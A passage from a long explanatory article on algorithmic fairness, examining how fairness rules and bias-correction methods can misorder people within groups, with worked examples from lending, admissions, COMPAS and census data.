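Suppose a court must keep false-positive rates equal across groups, and it detains three people with a risk of 0.2 while releasing people from the same group with a risk of 0.6. On average, 2.4 of the three would not have committed a crime. The court could instead release them and detain six of the riskier people, of whom 2.4 on average would not have committed a crime either. The false-positive rate stays the same, but the court prevents 3.6 crimes on average instead of 0.6. The three additional crimes prevented outweigh the three extra detentions, as long as detaining someone does less harm than the crime it prevents.

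Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, traded fairness off against performance instead of strictly requiring it. They too found that the best rule compares a person's chance of the outcome with a cut-off, but their cut-off can vary from person to person. Their method trains one model to predict the outcome and another to predict group membership, then combines the two. If a bank knows who belongs to which group, it uses one cut-off per group. If it has to guess from other features, two women can face different cut-offs because one's record looks more typical of women, and the bank can reject the stronger applicant while accepting the weaker one.

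A related problem arises when the rule compares only similar people, such as defendants with the same number of prior convictions. Corbett-Davies and colleagues showed that the best cut-off then depends on both race and convictions. A court might detain a defendant with a risk of 0.2 and release one of the same race with a risk of 0.25 and a different number of convictions. Favier and Calders count this version of demographic parity as safe, but only because they treat each set of comparable people as a separate group. In *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025), the cut-offs also vary from person to person when a rule has to be fair by several characteristics at once. A bank that adjusts for both race and sex could order applicants correctly within every subgroup and still misorder women as a whole.

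#### An optimum without cherry-picking may not be the only one

Passing the test guarantees that at least one optimal rule doesn't cherry-pick, but others may. Suppose equal opportunity requires a bank to lend to half of the people who would repay, so that *s* is 0.30 in the example population. The bank could lend to two thirds of the stronger half, which gives *r* = 0.37. Or it could lend to everyone in the weaker half and one third of the stronger half, which gives *r* = 0.03. A bank that loses any money on a default prefers the first plan, but a lender that wants to reach people who would repay and doesn't mind defaults finds both equally good.

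The guarantee also applies only to the best rule for someone who knows everyone's true chances. A bank that trains a model under demographic parity may not find that rule, or may use inaccurate scores, and could then cherry-pick even though demographic parity doesn't require it.

### Measures that can force it

By contrast, Favier and Calders proved that any figure that rises with both *r* and *s* can force cherry-picking, unless it is the same everywhere on the efficient edge. For any such figure, and any population in which no single combination of features accounts for more than a negligible share of people, there is some way to divide the population into two groups, and some performance measure, for which *every* optimal rule cherry-picks.

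In their proof, Favier and Calders form the groups by cutting the population into thin slices of people with similar chances of the outcome. In each slice, they put people near the middle into one group and people near the two ends into the other. The groups have the same base rate, but outcomes in the middle group are slightly harder to predict, so its achievable pairs lie just inside those of the other group. They make the middle group a small minority and choose a performance measure that favours an efficient rule for the majority. Among the rules for the minority that match the majority's fairness value, one that cherry-picks scores highest on the same performance measure.

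This is an existence proof, and real groups don't form in this way. But the performance measure can be an ordinary one. Suppose a university has 300 female applicants, of whom 150 have a 0.9 chance of graduating and 150 have a 0.3 chance. To match the men, precision for women has to be two thirds. To avoid neglecting either kind of mistake, the university tries to maximize the product of the share of future graduates it admits and the share of future dropouts it rejects.

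| Plan | Stronger women admitted | Weaker women admitted | Graduates admitted | Dropouts rejected | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary threshold | 150 | about 95 | 91% | 32% | 0.29 |
| Best plan | 110 | 70 | 67% | 50% | 0.33 |

Both plans have the required precision. The best plan turns away 40 of the stronger women while admitting 70 of the weaker ones. The university would like to reject more dropouts, but rejecting only weaker women would raise precision above two thirds, so it has to reject some of the stronger ones as well.

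#### The university that admits no women

Favier and Calders also give a numerical version of their own admissions example, again with a required precision of two thirds. They use Corbett-Davies and colleagues' performance measure, which here is the number of graduates minus a fixed cost for each place. As with the bank's loans, only the number of women admitted matters once precision is fixed. Each place produces two thirds of a graduate on average, so an ordinary threshold is best if a place costs less than that, and admitting as few women as possible is best if it costs more. With the 300 applicants above and a cost of 0.7, the ordinary threshold is worth about −8, while admitting 11 of the stronger women and 7 of the weaker ones is worth −0.6. The university therefore prefers this cherry-picking plan to the ordinary threshold, but it would do better to admit no women, which is worth zero.

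Admitting nobody is very bad for women, but it isn't cherry-picking, because no weaker woman is admitted in place of a stronger one. Favier and Calders acknowledge that this is the optimum, and point out that other performance measures might favour cherry-picking. It is also debatable whether admitting nobody satisfies equal precision, because precision is undefined when nobody is admitted.

Another weakness of the example is that it is a better fit for a university that already favours men than for a neutral one that merely optimises. If a place costs 0.7, a university that was free to choose would admit only men whose chance of graduating was above 0.7, so precision for men would also be above 0.7. Precision can be as low as two thirds only if the university is more lenient towards men than its own costs justify.

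#### How much the result proves

Favier and Calders claim that for many measures there is no general guarantee of an optimum without cherry-picking, and that a practitioner often can't tell in advance whether a particular problem has such an optimum. They don't claim that equal precision always leads to cherry-picking, or that it does so for every way of dividing a population. Ordinary thresholds were optimal in two of the three populations that Baumann and colleagues simulated, and in all three COMPAS settings.

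They expect the problem to arise fairly often, because their proof assumes that predictions are worse for a minority than for the majority, and data on marginalised groups are often poor. The worry is reasonable, but the proof also requires a suitable performance measure, and they give no evidence of how often the two conditions occur together. They leave that question open and note that answering it would require almost perfect knowledge of people's true chances.

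A figure that takes the same value everywhere on the efficient edge is an exception to the theorem. It would in effect measure cherry-picking directly, since it could differ between groups only if at least one of them was off the edge. Favier and Calders warn that the figure might still behave differently for other groups, so this is no guarantee either.

They object to using fairness measures as targets, citing Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. They still consider the measures necessary for judging a model.

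### Equalised odds and the lottery

Equalised odds requires two figures to match at once, so the results above don't cover it. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed the rule in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* and showed how to satisfy it by adjusting an existing model's decisions. Favier and Calders credit them with first showing that a fairness rule can make cherry-picking necessary.

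Hardt and colleagues describe each group by its false-positive rate and its true-positive rate, which is the share of people with the outcome whom the decision maker selects. For a model that only outputs yes or no, the achievable pairs again form a parallelogram, which is a mirrored and rescaled version of the earlier one. Its corners correspond to rejecting everyone, following the model, doing the opposite of the model and selecting everyone. To satisfy equalised odds, the bank must choose a point that lies in both groups' parallelograms.

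Suppose a bank's model selects 80% of the people in group A who would repay and 20% of those who would default. In group B the model is less accurate, and selects only 60% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would default. The bank can't raise B to A's level without better predictions, so it brings A down to B's. It picks one third of A's applicants at random, ignores the model's advice about them and gives each a 20% chance of a loan. The rates in A become

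*true-positive rate: ⅔ × 0.8 + ⅓ × 0.2 = 0.6*

*false-positive rate: ⅔ × 0.2 + ⅓ × 0.2 = 0.2*

If group A has 150 applicants who would repay and 150 who would default, the number of good borrowers who get a loan falls from 120 to 90. The number of defaulters who get one stays at 30. Nothing changes for anyone in group B.

This is cherry-picking, because an applicant with a positive recommendation from the model can lose the lottery while one with a negative recommendation wins. It is mild, since an applicant in A still has a 73% chance of a loan with a positive recommendation and a 7% chance with a negative one. But the bank can't avoid it by replacing the lottery with another rule. The target rates lie inside A's achievable set, so by the swapping argument any rule that achieves them must pass over some applicants for weaker ones.

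If the model gives a range of scores rather than a yes or no, the bank can limit the harm to applicants with middling scores. It can set two cut-offs for group A, accept everyone above the higher one, reject everyone below the lower one and hold a lottery for those in between. The bank can avoid cherry-picking altogether only if the two groups' ROC curves, which show the best achievable rates, meet at some point other than selecting everyone or no one. It could then use an ordinary threshold in each group at that point, although this may be far from the rates the bank would like.

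The adjustment can reduce a model's performance. According to *Attainability and Optimality* (2022), the adjusted model performs no better than the original did in its worst group, and often performs worse.

Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in this because the decision maker now loses customers in group A when it predicts badly for group B, and can recover them by collecting better data on B. In the example, the bank could drop the lottery once it found 80% of B's good borrowers at the same false-positive rate. But until then, the bank's ignorance about group B also harms 30 good borrowers in group A, who can do nothing about it.

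The bank can satisfy equal opportunity alone without a lottery if it has a full range of scores. It can raise A's cut-off until it selects 60% of those in A who would repay, and it will also make fewer bad loans. The lottery is necessary only because equalised odds also requires A's false-positive rate to be as high as B's.

### When fairness means equal benefit

Demographic parity treats every selection as an equal benefit to the person selected, which is often unrealistic. For example, a drug with severe side effects may save a patient who has the disease and harm one who doesn't. Wilms and Heitz therefore extended the analysis in 2026 to fairness measures that compare how much people in each group gain or lose from the decisions.

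Suppose treatment is worth 1 to a patient with the disease and −1 to a patient without it. A patient with probability *p* of having the disease then gains 2*p* − 1 on average, which is zero when *p* is 0.5. Wilms and Heitz proved that an upper-bound threshold may be optimal if such a break-even point exists between 0 and 1. If selection helps everyone or harms everyone, only lower-bound thresholds can be optimal.

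This agrees with the test of Favier and Calders for measures that average the benefit over a whole group. The average benefit rises when a hospital treats more people who have the disease or spares more people who don't, so both derivatives are positive. If everyone benefits from selection, sparing people reduces the average benefit, so the derivatives have opposite signs.

A hospital that has to close a gap in benefit between two groups might turn away the patients most likely to be ill, because it can lose less that way. Suppose it values treating a sick patient at 1 and treating a healthy one at −0.5, as the decision maker does in a simulation by Wilms and Heitz, and has to reduce the total benefit of the better-off group by 0.8. It could turn away one patient with a 0.9 chance of having the disease and lose 0.85 in expected value, or turn away four patients with a 0.6 chance each and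 lose 1.6.

In the simulation, the decision maker starts with a cut-off of 0.33 for both groups. As the permitted gap in average benefit shrinks, the decision maker moves the cut-offs apart. At a gap of about 0.18, it selects everyone in one group and uses a cut-off of 0.42 in the other. To shrink the gap further, it starts rejecting the strongest members of the first group. If it kept to lower-bound thresholds and a gap of zero, it would lose significant utility.

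A fairness measure that includes the harm from wrong selections is more likely to force cherry-picking than one that only counts selections. This could happen in lending if a regulator asked for equal average benefit and counted a default as a harm to the borrower.

Wilms and Heitz assume that the decision maker maximises an average over people, such as profit per applicant, and has to satisfy one fairness measure at a time. Under these assumptions, they prove that the best rule puts each group in either exactly the right order or exactly the reverse order. Partial misordering can be optimal for the university that admits 110 stronger and 70 weaker women because it maximises the product of two rates, which isn't an average over people. Partial misordering can also be optimal under equalised odds and sufficiency, which the theorem doesn't cover because each requires two figures to match.

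## What do standard bias-correction methods do inside each group?

The results so far describe the best rule for a decision maker who knows everyone's true chances, but developers rarely work out that rule. They usually apply a bias-correction method from a software library to a model. Moving only each group's cut-off keeps the people in that group in the same order. Methods that change the data or the training usually reorder people within each group, sometimes slightly and sometimes completely, even though they are meant to close a gap between groups.

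### How much the order changes

Goethals, Favier and Calders (2024), in *Reranking Individuals*, compared seven methods on five datasets. For each dataset they trained a neural network with one hidden layer of 200 nodes, applied each method with its default settings, and compared people's scores before and after.

To compare two rankings they used Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of people:

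*τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs*

If a method turns the ranking A, B, C, D, E into B, A, C, E, D, it reverses two of the ten pairs, so tau is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Tau is 1 when the order is unchanged, −1 when it is exactly reversed, and 0 when the new order is uncorrelated with the old one.

Four of the seven methods change the scores:

- Learned fair representations re-encodes people's records to remove information about their group and keep the rest.
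- The disparate impact remover adjusts features so that the groups look alike, while keeping the order of people within each group.
- Adversarial debiasing trains the model against a second model that tries to guess people's group from the first one's output.
- The meta fair classifier takes a fairness measure as an input and trains a model to satisfy it.

The table gives tau within each group, with the group that the method is meant to protect first.

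| Dataset and groups | Learned fair representations | Disparate impact remover | Adversarial debiasing | Meta fair classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, high income (women / men) | 0.00 / 0.03 | 0.73 / 0.76 | 0.78 / 0.81 | 0.64 / 0.66 |
| COMPAS, low risk (African-American / other) | 0.15 / 0.53 | 0.88 / 0.96 | 0.93 / 0.95 | 0.90 / 0.94 |
| Dutch census, prestigious job (women / men) | −0.01 / 0.00 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.81 / 0.91 | 0.85 / 0.79 |
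| Law students, passing the bar (non-white / white) | 0.62 / 0.52 | 0.88 / 0.86 | 0.90 / 0.91 | −0.87 / −0.74 |
| School pupils, good maths marks (boys / girls) | 0.25 / 0.22 | 0.89 / 0.89 | 0.73 / 0.68 | 0.84 / 0.79 |

The disparate impact remover reversed the order of fewer than one in 200 pairs in the Dutch census data, but about one in seven pairs of women in the Adult data, which come from the 1994 American census. Although the method is designed to preserve order within groups, it can still reverse pairs because a network trained on the adjusted features may weigh them differently. Retraining alone may also cause some of the reordering, since a network trained twice on the same data rarely gives identical scores.

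#### Two extreme cases

Learned fair representations, a method for removing information about sex, left almost nothing of the original order on the Adult data. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the outcome, here a high income, scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it, so random scores have an AUC of 0.5. The method lowered the AUC from 0.81 to 0.50 among women and from 0.83 to 0.51 among men, but the AUC for everyone together was still 0.62. A score that ranked every man above every woman would also have an AUC of about 0.62, because about 31% of the men and 11% of the women in these data have a high income. The method's scores therefore apparently contained little information besides sex.

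This model still came close to demographic parity, because it predicted a high income for only 0.5% of people. Its accuracy was 76.6%, barely above the 76% or so from predicting a low income for everyone. The default settings probably explain much of this poor result. In *When mitigating bias is unfair*, Krco, Laugel and colleagues (2023) chose settings for the same method on the Adult data and reached an accuracy of 81.7%, with selection rates for men and women within 7% of each other. The zeros in the table are therefore better evidence about untuned use of the method than about the method itself.

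The meta fair classifier largely reversed the ranking in the law data, with a tau of −0.76 for the whole population. A school that admitted everyone above a cut-off on the new scores would in effect be using an upper-bound threshold, choosing the students least likely to pass the bar. This looks more like a reversed sign somewhere in the process than a loss of accuracy in exchange for fairness, because the AUC fell from 0.882 to 0.122 and reversing the scores would bring it back to 0.878. Goethals and colleagues take the result as a sign of how random the effects can be, but a random shuffle would give a tau near zero. A developer who ran any basic check would notice the problem, since accuracy fell from 90% to 22%.

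### Is the new order worse?

Tau measures how much the order changed, but not whether the new order is better. On the Adult data, adversarial debiasing reversed about a tenth of the pairs within each group, yet the AUC rose from 0.811 to 0.834 among women and from 0.826 to 0.843 among men. On the pupils' data, the same method lowered the AUC among boys from 0.819 to 0.757, although that dataset has only 649 pupils.

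On COMPAS, three of the methods reversed the order of 2% to 6% of pairs of defendants within each group and changed the AUC by at most 0.01. Some defendants moved up the ranking and others moved down, with no evidence that either order was more accurate. A defendant near the cut-off could be detained or released depending on which method the developer chose.

The reordering also doesn't reliably improve fairness between groups. In COMPAS, learned fair representations widened the gap between the two groups' shares of people predicted to be low-risk from 38 to 87 percentage points. *FairSelect* (2026), a paper on clinical prediction, also reports that only a minority of runs with a single method improved fairness, while many had no benefit or widened gaps between subgroups.

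### Cut-offs and random flips

The other three methods change only the decisions, not the scores. Threshold optimisation gives each group its own cut-off, so it always accepts a group's highest-scoring members first.

Reject option classification changes the decisions that the model is least sure about. Suppose the original cut-off is 0.5 and, among people with scores between 0.4 and 0.6, the method accepts every woman and rejects every man. This is the same as using a cut-off of 0.4 for women and 0.6 for men, so it also keeps the order within each group.

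The third method is the equalised-odds lottery of Hardt and colleagues. The software uses only the model's yes-or-no decisions, not its scores, so if it has to turn 10% of a group's yeses into noes, an applicant with a score of 0.95 is as likely to lose a loan as one with 0.51. Running the lottery again would reject different people.

All three methods have a tau of 1 because tau compares scores, which none of the methods changes. Goethals and colleagues point out that this is misleading for the equalised-odds method, whose lottery can still misorder people. To catch this kind of cherry-picking, an auditor has to compare the final decisions as well as the scores.

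### When reordering a group makes sense

A low tau isn't necessarily a fault, because the original order may be biased. Theorem 3.7 in *Reranking Individuals* states exactly when a decision maker needs to change that order.

For each person, the theorem compares a fair probability *p*, the chance of the outcome without bias, with the score *S* that a model learns from biased data. In the paper's example, a person with *x* years of education has a fair probability *x*/50 of a high income, whatever their sex, but a woman's score is 10% lower. A man and a woman with 26 years of education both have a fair probability of 0.52. His score is 0.52 and hers is 0.468, so a cut-off of 0.5 accepts him and rejects her. Lowering the cut-off for women to 0.45 reproduces the decisions that the fair probabilities would give, without changing how women rank relative to each other.

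The theorem says that separate cut-offs on the biased score can reproduce every optimal fair rule if and only if, for almost every pair *x* and *x′* in the same group,

*p(x) ≤ p(x′) implies S(x) ≤ S(x′)*

This is essentially within-group monotonicity, with the fair probability as the true chance. To see why the condition is necessary, suppose Ann has a higher fair probability than Beth but a lower score. A fair rule with a cut-off between their fair probabilities accepts Ann and rejects Beth. No cut-off on the score can do that, because any cut-off low enough to accept Ann also accepts Beth. If no such pair exists, every cut-off on the fair probability corresponds to some cut-off on the score.

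*"Patriarchy Hurts Men Too." Does Your Model Agree?* (Favier and Calders, 2024) gives an example where cut-offs fail. Two men apply for a job, and the hiring model unfairly favours men. One writes his CV in the first person and the other in the third, so the second CV repeatedly uses the word "he". The model scores the second man higher because his CV makes his gender easier to detect. A separate cut-off for men leaves the first man ranked below the second, and only reordering the applicants can correct that.

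If the scores already rank people correctly within each group, Goethals and colleagues see no practical reason to use anything other than a separate cut-off for each group, at least for rules such as demographic parity and equal opportunity. They make exceptions for cases where the law forbids treating otherwise identical people differently because of their group, or where the decision maker doesn't know who belongs to which group.

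The theorem doesn't justify the methods in the table, because a biased order is a reason to make only certain changes. In the CV example, a useful method would have to raise the man who wrote in the first person. A rule such as demographic parity only compares men with women, so a method can't use it to identify which men the model has underrated.

It's also hard to check whether a method has made the right changes. The AUC is calculated as if the recorded outcomes were correct, so if they are biased, a fairer ranking may have a lower AUC. Goethals and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the recorded outcomes are correct in order to measure performance, even though the methods they study are meant to correct for bias.

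### Hair length as a stand-in for sex

Because using sex or race in a decision may be illegal, some methods use group membership during training but not in the finished model. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) showed in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* how this can misorder people. A model that doesn't use an applicant's sex can raise the selection rate for women only by favouring features that are more common among women. If the features reveal everyone's sex, a powerful enough method can reconstruct it and in effect apply separate cut-offs for men and women. If they reveal it only partly, women with atypical records can miss out, as they can under Menon and Williamson's rule, and some men gain.

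Lipton and colleagues illustrated this with 2,000 invented job candidates. The women have 5 years of experience on average and the men 11. The women also tend to have longer hair. Past employers looked only at experience. In the formula that generated the data, a candidate's chance of being hired passes 50% at about 10 years of experience and reaches 99% at 12. Lipton and colleagues then applied a method by Zafar and colleagues, which nearly equalised the hiring rates by favouring long hair. It rejected several short-haired women whose 12 or more years of experience had made them almost certain to be hired, and it hired several long-haired men whose experience alone wouldn't have got them the job. With a lower cut-off for women, the employer would have hired the most experienced women first.

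The second test used about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme in computer science at a large American university. The university had admitted men and women at almost the same rate, so the researchers created a bias by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. They trained models on half the data and tested them on the rest.

The other features, such as country and field of interest, were only weakly related to sex (a model that predicted sex from them had an AUC of 0.59). The method still changed 43 applicants from admitted to rejected, including 5 women whose records looked more like a man's. Many of the applicants who gained were men whose records looked more like a woman's. The harm was much milder than in the hair example, because only a few women lost admission and most of the changes were close to the cut-off. But the rule was supposed to help women, and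 separate cut-offs would not have required rejecting any of them.

Separate cut-offs also narrowed the gap between groups more than the method of Zafar and colleagues. Without correction, the women's admission rate was 71.4% of the men's. The Zafar method could raise this to at most 77.6%. Separate cut-offs raised it to 78.3% with the same accuracy, and to about 100% if accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

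The researchers repeated the comparison on five public datasets, this time without adding any bias. At the same accuracy as the group-blind method, separate cut-offs brought the two groups to almost exactly equal selection rates on four of the five datasets, while the group-blind method did so on only one. On the fifth, an income dataset, the group-blind method lowered the ratio of the two groups' selection rates from 31% to 29%, while separate cut-offs raised it to 53%. These figures show that the group-blind method gives a worse trade-off, but they don't measure how many people it put in the wrong order.

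### Splitting inequality into two parts

Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, borrowed a measure of income inequality from economics to show how much of an algorithm's unfairness lies within groups. They give each person a benefit *b*, which is 1 if the decision is correct, 2 if the person is accepted without deserving it, and 0 if the person deserves acceptance and is rejected. For *n* people with an average benefit μ, they measure inequality as

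*I = (1/2n) × Σ [(bᵢ/μ)² − 1]*

This total is the sum of two parts. Write *n_g* for the size of group *g* and *μ_g* for its average benefit. Then

*between groups = Σ n_g (μ_g − μ)² / (2nμ²)*

*within groups = Σ (bᵢ − μ_g)² / (2nμ²)*

where the second sum compares each person with the average of their own group. The paper's example has ten people in three groups.

| Group | Deserves acceptance | Accepted | Benefit | Average benefit |
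|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes, no | yes, no | 1, 1 | 1 |
| 2 | no, yes, no, no | no, no, yes, yes | 1, 0, 2, 2 | 1.25 |
| 3 | yes, no, yes, yes | yes, no, yes, no | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 |

The average benefit is 1 and the total inequality is 0.2, of which only 0.025 is between groups and 0.175 is within them. The algorithm accepts exactly half of every group, so it satisfies demographic parity, even though in group 2 it rejects the one person who deserves acceptance and accepts two who don't.

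Suppose the algorithm accepts the deserving person in group 2 instead of one of the undeserving people it had accepted there. It still accepts half the group, and the group's average benefit is still 1.25, so the part between groups stays at 0.025. The part within groups falls from 0.175 to 0.075. Accepting a deserving person instead of an undeserving one from the same group always lowers the part within groups, as long as the number of people accepted from each group stays the same.

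The measure is still broader than cherry-picking, because it counts every mistake. If everyone in a group has a 50% chance of repaying a loan, a bank can't put them in the wrong order, but some borrowers will default and some rejected applicants would have repaid, which counts as inequality within the group. Within-group inequality can therefore rise because of more misordering, a change in the number of people accepted, or worse predictions.

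Speicher and colleagues used COMPAS data to test what happens when a developer reduces only the inequality between groups. They trained a series of simple statistical models with an increasingly strict limit on the difference in false-negative rates between white and non-white defendants. As inequality between the groups fell, inequality among white defendants rose almost steadily. Over part of the range of limits, total inequality also rose.

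Removing inequality between groups could reduce total inequality only slightly. When the researchers varied the cut-off of an ordinary model on the same data, inequality between groups defined by race and sex never exceeded about 0.01, while total inequality reached almost 0.6. A method that removes inequality between groups can easily add more inequality within them than it removes. But when there are only a few groups, most inequality is usually within them, so the small share between groups doesn't show that the difference between them is unimportant.

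### Similar results, different people

Evaluations of these methods usually measure group averages. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025), for example, found that improvements in fairness coincide with lower selection rates for the privileged group and higher ones for the other group. Two methods can produce the same averages while changing decisions for different people.

Krco and colleagues measured how much bias-correction methods differ in whose decisions they change. They trained a network on each of five datasets, applied up to five methods, and tuned them to similar levels of accuracy and fairness. On every dataset, among people whose decision changed under at least one method, fewer than 9% had a decision that changed under every method.

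The overlap was below 2% for the demographic-parity methods on one credit dataset, but it could hardly have been larger, because one method changed only 0.4% of decisions and another changed 18%. The Adult result is more informative. The methods there changed between 9% and 19% of decisions, so the overlap could have been as high as about 45%. The methods weren't quite equivalent even on Adult, since the least accurate was right 77% of the time and the others about 82% or 83%.

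The same method can also affect different people each time it is trained. Over ten runs on the Adult data, adversarial debiasing changed 11.6% of decisions on average, but only 4.2% of people had their decision changed in all ten runs. For learned fair representations, the figures were 11.7% and 2.4%. Threshold optimisation affected almost the same people in every run, with figures of 8.6% and 8.5%.

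To bring men's and women's selection rates together on the Adult data, a method should accept more women or fewer men. More than 37% of the changes made by exponentiated gradient reduction instead rejected women or accepted men, as did more than 15% of those made by learned fair representations. Krco and colleagues note that such changes may help keep the model accurate. The changes are also a sign of reordering within a group. Under the original cut-off, every accepted woman scored higher than every rejected woman, so a method that rejects a previously accepted woman and accepts a previously rejected one has reversed their order.

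Most of the methods mainly changed decisions for people whose original scores were close to the cut-off. Krco and colleagues treat this as a preliminary finding, but if it holds, many of the reversed pairs are people with similar chances, and getting their order wrong does little harm. A more serious problem may be that some people get no help. Among people under 26 in the Adult data, almost every demographic-parity method selected one sex at less than half the rate of the other, although the rates were nearly equal in the whole population.

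#### Reducing the arbitrary changes

*Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a survey of work on models that perform equally well but disagree about individuals, reports that fairness constraints can increase such disagreement. It also cites evidence that combining several models can reduce the disagreement without giving up fairness. Combining models should help with differences that come from chance in training, but it won't help if all the models make the same mistake, such as favouring long hair.

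Another approach is to change fewer decisions. *Controlled Model Debiasing through Minimal and Interpretable Updates* (Di Gennaro, Laugel and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty for departing from the original model. On COMPAS and law school data, this method changed fewer decisions than its competitors and reached similar fairness and accuracy. In one COMPAS example it changed 8% of decisions, raised the ratio of the two racial groups' selection rates from 60% to 78%, and lowered accuracy from 66% to 62%.

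A method that changes fewer decisions can still change the wrong ones. The model isn't given a defendant's race when it makes a decision, so it has to rely on other features, as in the hair example. In the COMPAS example, one of the two factors behind the changes applied mainly to older people. Two defendants of the same race with the same original score could therefore get different decisions because of their age.

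Developers can check for reordering by reporting how well each method preserves the order within groups. *Fairness-aware PageRank via Edge Reweighting* (2025) does this for PageRank, an algorithm that ranks the items in a network by the links between them. It calculates the correlation between the old and new rankings within each group, then averages the results, weighted by group size. This average can be high even when a small group has been badly reordered, so it is better to report each group's correlation as well.

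## Can an accurate score misorder the members of a group, and can it be repaired?

An employer who shortlists people in order of a calibrated score can pass over a group's stronger candidates, even without using a fairness rule or bias-correction method. If the score is calibrated only for the population as a whole, then among women or among immigrants who score 0.6, the share who are qualified can be very different from 60%. Within one group, people who score 0.6 can even be less likely to be qualified than people who score 0.4.

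### A score that is right overall and wrong in both groups

Suppose 200 people apply for a job, and the employer's model scores them only on whether they have taken a certain training course. Those who have get 0.6, and those who haven't get 0.4.

| Score | Group | Applicants | Qualified | Share qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | A | 80 | 56 | 70% |
| 0.6 | B | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| 0.4 | A | 20 | 16 | 80% |
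| 0.4 | B | 80 | 24 | 30% |

The score is perfectly calibrated, since 60 of the 100 people with a score of 0.6 are qualified, as are 40 of the 100 with a score of 0.4. But in both groups, the people who took the course are less likely to be qualified than those who didn't, perhaps because weaker candidates feel they need it more. The course looks like a good sign overall only because members of group A are more likely both to take it and to be qualified.

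If the employer shortlists the 100 people with the higher score, it takes the 80 members of A with a 70% chance of being qualified and rejects the 20 with an 80% chance. From B, it takes the 20 people with a 20% chance and rejects the 80 with a 30% chance. The shortlist contains 60 qualified people. It would contain 64 if the employer took the same number from each group but chose the members most likely to be qualified.

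This is an example of Simpson's paradox, which *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data* (2025) describes as a relationship between two variables that holds in a population but reverses within its parts. Edward Simpson described it in 1951, although Pearson and Yule had noticed similar effects around 1900.

Okati, Tsirtsis and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *On the Within-Group Fairness of Screening Classifiers*, showed that because of the paradox, employers drawing up shortlists need more from a score than calibration. Earlier work had found that if a score is calibrated, a lower-bound threshold gives the shortest list that can be expected to contain a given number of qualified people. But the same threshold can reject a group's stronger candidates in favour of weaker ones. This can happen even if the order is wrong in only one group, between one score level above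 the cut-off and one below it.

### How often it happens in census records

To measure how common such reversals are, Okati and colleagues used US census records of about 3.2 million people, treating employment as a stand-in for being qualified. They trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, on 100,000 of the records, and it predicted employment with about 74% accuracy. They used another 50,000 records to sort its output into calibrated score levels, each containing about the same number of people. They repeated the test with groups defined by citizenship, race, gender and disability.

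They counted a person as at risk if members of the same group at some higher score level were less likely to be employed. With 15 levels, more than 30% of people who were not US citizens were at risk, but almost nobody born in the US was. People born in the US made up 86% of the population, so the overall score at each level mostly reflected their employment rate. In general, minority members were much more likely to be at risk than majority members.

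The risk also grew with the number of levels. Across the whole population, it was below 5% with up to 10 levels and above 12% with 40, whichever characteristic defined the groups. More levels usually make a calibrated score more useful, so Okati and colleagues suggest that high accuracy may bring unfairness within groups.

These figures probably overstate how many people would lose a place. A person at risk is passed over only if a weaker person who wrongly ranks ahead is in the same pool of applicants and the cut-off falls between their two levels. In simulated pools of 100 people, the risk was slightly lower than in the whole population, because some pools contained no such weaker person.

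Some of the reversals may also be due to chance. With 40 levels, each contains about 1,250 of the 50,000 calibration records, and a minority that makes up 5% of the population contributes about 60 of them. An employment rate estimated from 60 people has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, but neighbouring levels are less than 3 points apart on average. Random error would therefore create many apparent reversals in small groups, and more as the number of levels rises, which is the pattern in the results.

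Sampling error can make a score appear to misorder patients. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026) reports that patients' risk rose with their score in every dataset, with one apparent exception. In a dataset of lung patients, those who scored zero had a slightly higher risk than those who scored one. But far fewer patients scored zero than any other score, and the exception disappeared after the researchers allowed for sampling error.

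Okati and colleagues acknowledge that employment is also a crude measure of qualification, since students and retired people count as unqualified. They suggest that educational attainment might be a better measure for academic hiring.

### Merging score levels

Okati and colleagues repair a score by merging some of its levels. Everyone in a merged level gets the same new score, equal to the share of them who are qualified, so the score stays calibrated. The employer can do this to any finished model without retraining it, and doesn't need to know an applicant's group when it makes a decision.

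For the 200 job applicants, the only possible merge gives everyone a score of 0.5. No one then has a lower score than a weaker member of the same group, but the score no longer contains any information. The employer now has to shortlist 120 applicants at random to expect 60 qualified people, instead of taking the 100 with the higher score.

When a score has more levels, there are usually several ways to merge them. Okati and colleagues look for the one that keeps the most levels, because finer scores allow shorter shortlists.

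#### Why the unrestricted problem is hard

If the employer can merge any levels, even the top with the bottom, finding the best merge is NP-hard. This means no known algorithm can solve every large case in a reasonable time.

The proof uses two mirrored groups. If a share *s* of group 1 is qualified at some level, a share 1 − *s* of group 2 is qualified at that level. So if one level is better than another for group 1, it is worse for group 2. Two merged levels can therefore satisfy both groups only if they have the same average.

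Suppose the shares in group 1 are 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7. Merging the first level with the last, and the second with the third, works because both pairs average 0.4. With many levels, the employer would have to divide a long list of numbers into two sets with equal averages. Okati and colleagues proved that deciding whether this is possible is NP-complete, so it is believed to have no fast general solution.

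Merging distant levels would also change the ranking of the whole population. If the employer merged a level at 0.1 with an equally large one at 0.9, people who had scored 0.1 would get 0.5 and overtake everyone at 0.4. Okati and colleagues therefore merge only neighbouring levels, which can give two people the same score but never reverses their order.

#### Three levels, worked through

A score with 40 levels still allows about 550 billion ways of merging neighbours. The pool adjacent violators algorithm is a simple way to choose one. It merges two neighbouring levels that are in the wrong order and repeats until no such pair is left. It works well when there is only one order to correct, but with several groups it can merge too many levels.

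Okati and colleagues give an example with three levels and two groups. Each group has the same number of people at every level. The table shows the share who are qualified, using one of the values their example allows.

| Level | Group 1 | Group 2 | Everyone (the score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.50 |
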